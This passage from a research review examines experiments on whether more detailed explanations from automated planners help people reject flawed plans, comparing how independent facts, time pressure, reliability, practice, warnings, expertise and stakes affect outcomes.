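Some participants had questions that the software couldn't answer. The researchers asked the group without explanations what explanations they would have liked, and 14% of the answers concerned the planner's model, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect, or whether a guitar could stay at the music lesson. Questions like these could expose a mistaken model, because the person asking may already know the answer.

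## Which features of the task and the person separate the outcomes?

Even a detail that reveals a planner error helps only if the operator has the time, the knowledge and a reason to check it against the facts. These conditions vary widely between experiments. The table covers the main experiments that added detail to an explanation or changed how it was displayed. Arrows point from less detail to more. A blank cell means that the researchers did not measure the outcome or that the condition is unclear.

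| Study | Detail added | Facts to check against | Time limit | Planner wrong | Warned of errors | Expertise | Trust or confidence | Flawed plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Longer reasons | Few | | 37–50% | | Novices | Rose | No better at telling right from wrong |
| Kim and colleagues | A paragraph of reasons | Only with links to sources | | 50% | | Novices | | 22% → 17% without links, 32% → 23% with them |
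| *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* | Reasons for a detour | Map | Told to hurry | 21% | | Novices | Less willing to delegate | Fell |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | The aid's arithmetic | Map, vehicle figures | 25 s | 25% | Yes | Students | Rose | 72% → 73% |
| *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* | The aid's arithmetic | Map, vehicle figures | 60 s | Up to 10% or 35% | Yes | Mostly students | No change | No overall change |
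| Tatasciore and colleagues, second experiment | The aid's arithmetic | Map, vehicle figures | 30 s | 20% | Yes | Students | No clear change | No change |
| Pharmer and colleagues, second experiment | The aid's confidence | Ships' courses | 8 s | | Yes | Novices | No clear change | 49% → 39%, not significant |
| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | One reason | Commander's messages | None while deciding | 33% | | Novices | No clear change | 46% → 81% |
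| The same experiment | Age of the report | Commander's messages | None while deciding | 33% | | Novices | Rose | 81% → 56% |
| Wright and colleagues, second experiment | Weighted list of hazards | Messages, fuller map | | 33% | | Novices | No change | 83% → 85% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | A drawn path | Walls | | 20% | | Online workers | | Rose |
| Das, Kim and Chernova | The meal each action serves | Delivery times | Meal deadlines | 15% | Yes | Online workers | | Rose in one game of two |
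| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Linked requirements and assumptions | Web browser | | 50% | | Technology employees | Rose after missed errors | 54% → 54% |
| Winikoff | Complete reasons instead of a contrast | | | | | | Fell | |

Whenever people clearly rejected more of the flawed plans, they had independent facts to compare with the explanation, such as walls or delivery times. People in the vehicle experiments also had such facts but rejected hardly any more of the wrong recommendations. Independent facts therefore seem necessary but not sufficient.

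The planner's error rate doesn't explain the pattern. Rejection improved with planners that were wrong 15%, 20% and 33% of the time, and stayed the same with others that were wrong 20% and 25% of the time. Warnings don't explain it either, and the table can't show much about expertise because almost all the participants were novices.

### Two similar studies with different results

Comparing rows of the table can also suggest the wrong cause. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more detail improved d'. In the first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 73 students did almost the same task, but more detail didn't significantly change d'. It only made them more inclined to agree with the aid (c fell from −0.30 to −0.48).

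The aid's reliability looks like a good explanation for the different outcomes. In the study where detail helped, the aid was wrong on 25% of missions, and the researchers described it as "only reasonably reliable". In the other, it was wrong on 20%, and the researchers described it as "a highly reliable system". Perhaps people check an aid's arithmetic only when they expect mistakes.

Tatasciore and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 88 new students, keeping the same error rate and description. They removed a six-second preview of each mission and labels showing how much was at stake, and put missions with less and more detail in separate blocks instead of mixing them. The benefit to d' mostly returned. The overall test narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), but the 95% confidence interval for the difference between less and more detail excluded zero.

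So the aid's reliability can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that mixing the missions may have kept people from developing a consistent way to use the extra information, but because they changed several things at once, they can't be sure which one mattered.

### Does a feature change what detail does?

A feature such as time pressure can make everyone less accurate without making detail any more or less useful. To find out whether it changes the effect of detail, researchers need to compare two differences:

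change in the effect of detail = (rejection with more detail − rejection with less, when the feature is present) − (the same difference when it is absent)

Some participants in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation. More detail raised the rate at which they rejected wrong recommendations from 62% to 67% when the aid was highly confident, and from 74% to 75% when it was only somewhat confident. The benefit of detail was about four points larger for the highly confident recommendations, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

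Such comparisons need large samples. If each person judges one plan, detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. Detecting a ten-point rise in rejection takes 770 people, so detecting a ten-point difference between two rises would take about 3,000.

### Time pressure and competing tasks

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. The 12-second limit is tight, since correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average when participants in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had up to 25 seconds.

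With the shorter time limit, people used the aid less accurately and reported a heavier workload. More detail improved accuracy and raised trust, but did not make up for the harm from time pressure. The improvement came more from accepting right recommendations than from rejecting wrong ones. Tatasciore and colleagues report a similar result for people who had another task to do at the same time, where more detail did not make up for the harm from the second task.

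Lack of time probably isn't the main reason people miss errors. Participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* had 60 seconds per mission, and their correct decisions took an average of 18.0 seconds with less detail and 13.5 with more. They had time left to check the aid's arithmetic against the map, but people with more detail didn't reject more wrong recommendations than people with less.

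### How often the planner is wrong

That study is also the best direct test of reliability's effect. The researchers randomly assigned 193 people to an aid that was accurate on either 65% or 90% of missions and gave information in medium or high detail. Of the 120 missions, 90 were identical at both reliability levels, and another 20 differed only in whether the aid's information and recommendation were right.

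Reliability had a large effect on trust, which averaged 3.14 out of 5 for the more reliable aid and 2.30 for the less reliable one. The level of detail had no significant effect on trust.

With medium detail, people made much less use of correct recommendations from the less reliable aid than from the more reliable one, a gap of about one standard deviation. With high detail, the gap was small and not significant. More detail therefore seems to keep people from being too sceptical of a mediocre planner. But the researchers counted a correct recommendation as properly used only if the participant also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate, so some of the improvement may have come from better judgments of that information.

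Detail didn't protect people from trusting a reliable aid too much. With high detail, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable aid but only 65% from the more reliable one. Those with the more reliable aid did no better with high detail than with medium detail, where they rejected 67%. The p-value of 0.02 for the drop from 76% to 65% appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.04. It is unclear whether reliability changed the effect of detail on rejection, because the test for this was not significant (p = 0.12).

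People can reject a smaller share of wrong plans and still let fewer errors through if the planner makes fewer errors. Suppose one planner is wrong on 30 of 100 missions and another on 10. If people reject 76% of the first planner's wrong plans and 65% of the second's, they approve about seven wrong plans from the first and three or four from the second. Checking a more reliable planner less closely can therefore be sensible, unless its rare errors are especially harmful.

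The researchers also varied what people expected, telling one group that mistakes might be "relatively common" and the other that they might happen "occasionally". People may have responded to these descriptions, to the errors they saw, or to both.

### Trust and practice over repeated trials

In *Evaluating the effects of enhanced autonomy transparency on trust*, Luo, Du and Yang asked 28 players about their trust after every round of a game instead of once at the end. The players searched a grid for gold while avoiding pits and a monster, and an assistant recommended each move. They saw only the recommendation on five maps, while on another five a display also listed every possible next square, the chance of each outcome there and the expected score. For example, a square that the assistant had determined to be safe had an even chance of containing gold worth 500 points, so its expected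 score was 250.

With the display, trust rose over the five maps to about 8 out of 9. Without it, trust did not change significantly and ended at about 6.8. People also accepted more recommendations with the display, although the acceptance rate was close to 100% throughout. Luo and colleagues report no effect on players' scores. (The statistics they print for this result are the same as those for acceptance and would be significant, so they must be a misprint.)

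The rise in trust was mostly justified, because the assistant scored about 91% as much as a player who could see the whole map. But the experiment can't rule out that the same display would also have built trust in a poor assistant, because this one always recommended one of the moves with the highest expected score given the information it had.

Practice can also make detail more useful. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students completed three blocks of 50 missions, with the order of the displays varying between people. In the first block, people with more detail did no better than people with less. In the third, people with more detail accepted more right recommendations, decided faster and had a higher d', by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. But there was no significant evidence that practice changed the effect of detail on how often people rejected wrong recommendations.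 Practice seems to have helped people use the aid's calculations mostly when these led to the right answer.

### Attention and expertise

Some people may be better able to use detail than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports a vehicle experiment that compared no, medium and high transparency. More transparency helped people use the aid more accurately only if they had greater attention control, which is the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions.

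This result fits the first RoboLeader experiment, in which people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong suggestions. The result is only a correlation, because researchers can't randomly assign people a level of attention control. People with greater attention control may also be more motivated or better at arithmetic. The accuracy measure combines accepting right advice with rejecting wrong advice, so greater attention control may not have helped people catch errors.

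Evidence on expertise is even more limited. None of the studies in the table compared experts with novices, and a few hours of practice can't substitute for years of work. Tatasciore and colleagues note that their students were still improving when the experiment ended.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested instructor pilots who used an aid to detect and handle ice on an aircraft. According to Luo and colleagues, pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that many pilots disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even though it was sometimes right. The experiment shows that experts can benefit from information about confidence, but not that they benefit more than novices, because all the participants were pilots.

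### Warning people about errors

A direct test of warnings would give everyone the same planner and explanations but tell only half of them how often the planner is wrong. Wang and colleagues (2009) did something similar with an aid that distinguished friendly soldiers from enemies. Luo and colleagues report that people who knew the aid's reliability had a response bias closer to the best value, but this isn't evidence of better sensitivity.

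The kind of warning also matters. Du, Huang and Yang (2020) gave 60 people different figures about an imperfect threat detector. People relied on it more appropriately when told how likely its current message was to be right than when told what share of real threats it caught. An operator approving a plan similarly needs to know how likely that plan is to be sound.

Warnings that vary from one recommendation to the next also seem to mainly change the threshold. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, correct decisions took an average of 12.0 seconds when the aid was somewhat confident and 10.3 seconds when it was highly confident, but the extra time did not significantly improve d'. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, messages telling people to check the display carefully did not improve accuracy either.

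Warning people about a system's errors can even protect their trust in it. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) in which people looked for camouflaged soldiers using an imperfect detector. After the detector made a mistake, people trusted it less unless they had read why such mistakes happen, for example because a tree's shadow can look like a person. Knowing the cause could help people predict the next error, or it could only make them more forgiving.

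### Deciding without a recommendation

People might examine a plan more critically if they had to make their own first. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* comes closest to testing this in the vehicle task. Its 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Without recommendations, they judged the accuracy of the system's information better but chose the right vehicle less often.

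This isn't quite the same as planning first, because nobody chose a vehicle and then reconsidered after seeing a recommendation. Choosing first might lead people to look at the map more carefully, but it could also make them reluctant to change their answer. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people answered before seeing the AI's advice and strongly tended to keep their own answers. Planning first might therefore help people reject flawed plans but also lead them to reject sound ones.

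### Raising the cost of a mistake

According to the cost-benefit account, people should check more carefully when mistakes have worse consequences. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) tested this in a similar vehicle task by reducing people's bonus more for mistakes on high-risk missions. Tatasciore and colleagues report that people in that experiment checked the aid's advice more often and rejected more wrong recommendations when the risk was higher.

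Tatasciore and colleagues used the same method in their first experiment but found no effect of risk on acceptance or rejection, and no sign that risk changed the effect of detail. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, which supports the cost-benefit account. Stakes can therefore affect how carefully people check, but not reliably. Stakes of a few dollars also can't represent the consequences of sending a convoy towards a bomb.

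### Which features have the strongest support?

The features below are in order of how strong the evidence is that they affect whether people reject flawed plans, or that they change the effect of more detailed explanations. Researchers tested all of them within single experiments.

1. Quick access to independent facts has the strongest support. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they had links to sources, and fewer wrong paths when they could see where a path crossed a wall.
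2. Reliability affects trust and changes how much detail helps people use right advice. The evidence that it changes the effect of detail on rejection is weak.
3. Practice makes detail more useful overall, but Tatasciore and colleagues did not find that it helps people catch more errors.
4. Attention control may determine who benefits from detail, but the evidence is correlational.
5. Higher stakes increased the rejection of wrong advice in some experiments but not in others.
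6. Statements of confidence change how readily people accept advice, with little sign that they make detail more useful.
7. Time pressure clearly reduces accuracy, but there is little evidence that it changes what detail does.

Evidence for the remaining features comes mainly from comparisons across experiments or from tests of something similar. Two of these features would be fairly easy to test directly, by randomly assigning people to receive a general warning or to make their own plan before seeing the planner's.

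Expertise is harder to study because experts differ from novices in several ways at once. A dispatcher may know that a door is locked, recognise an unrealistic travel time and take the job more seriously than a student. If she catches more errors, it may be because she has facts the planner lacks, and a novice given the same facts might do just as well.
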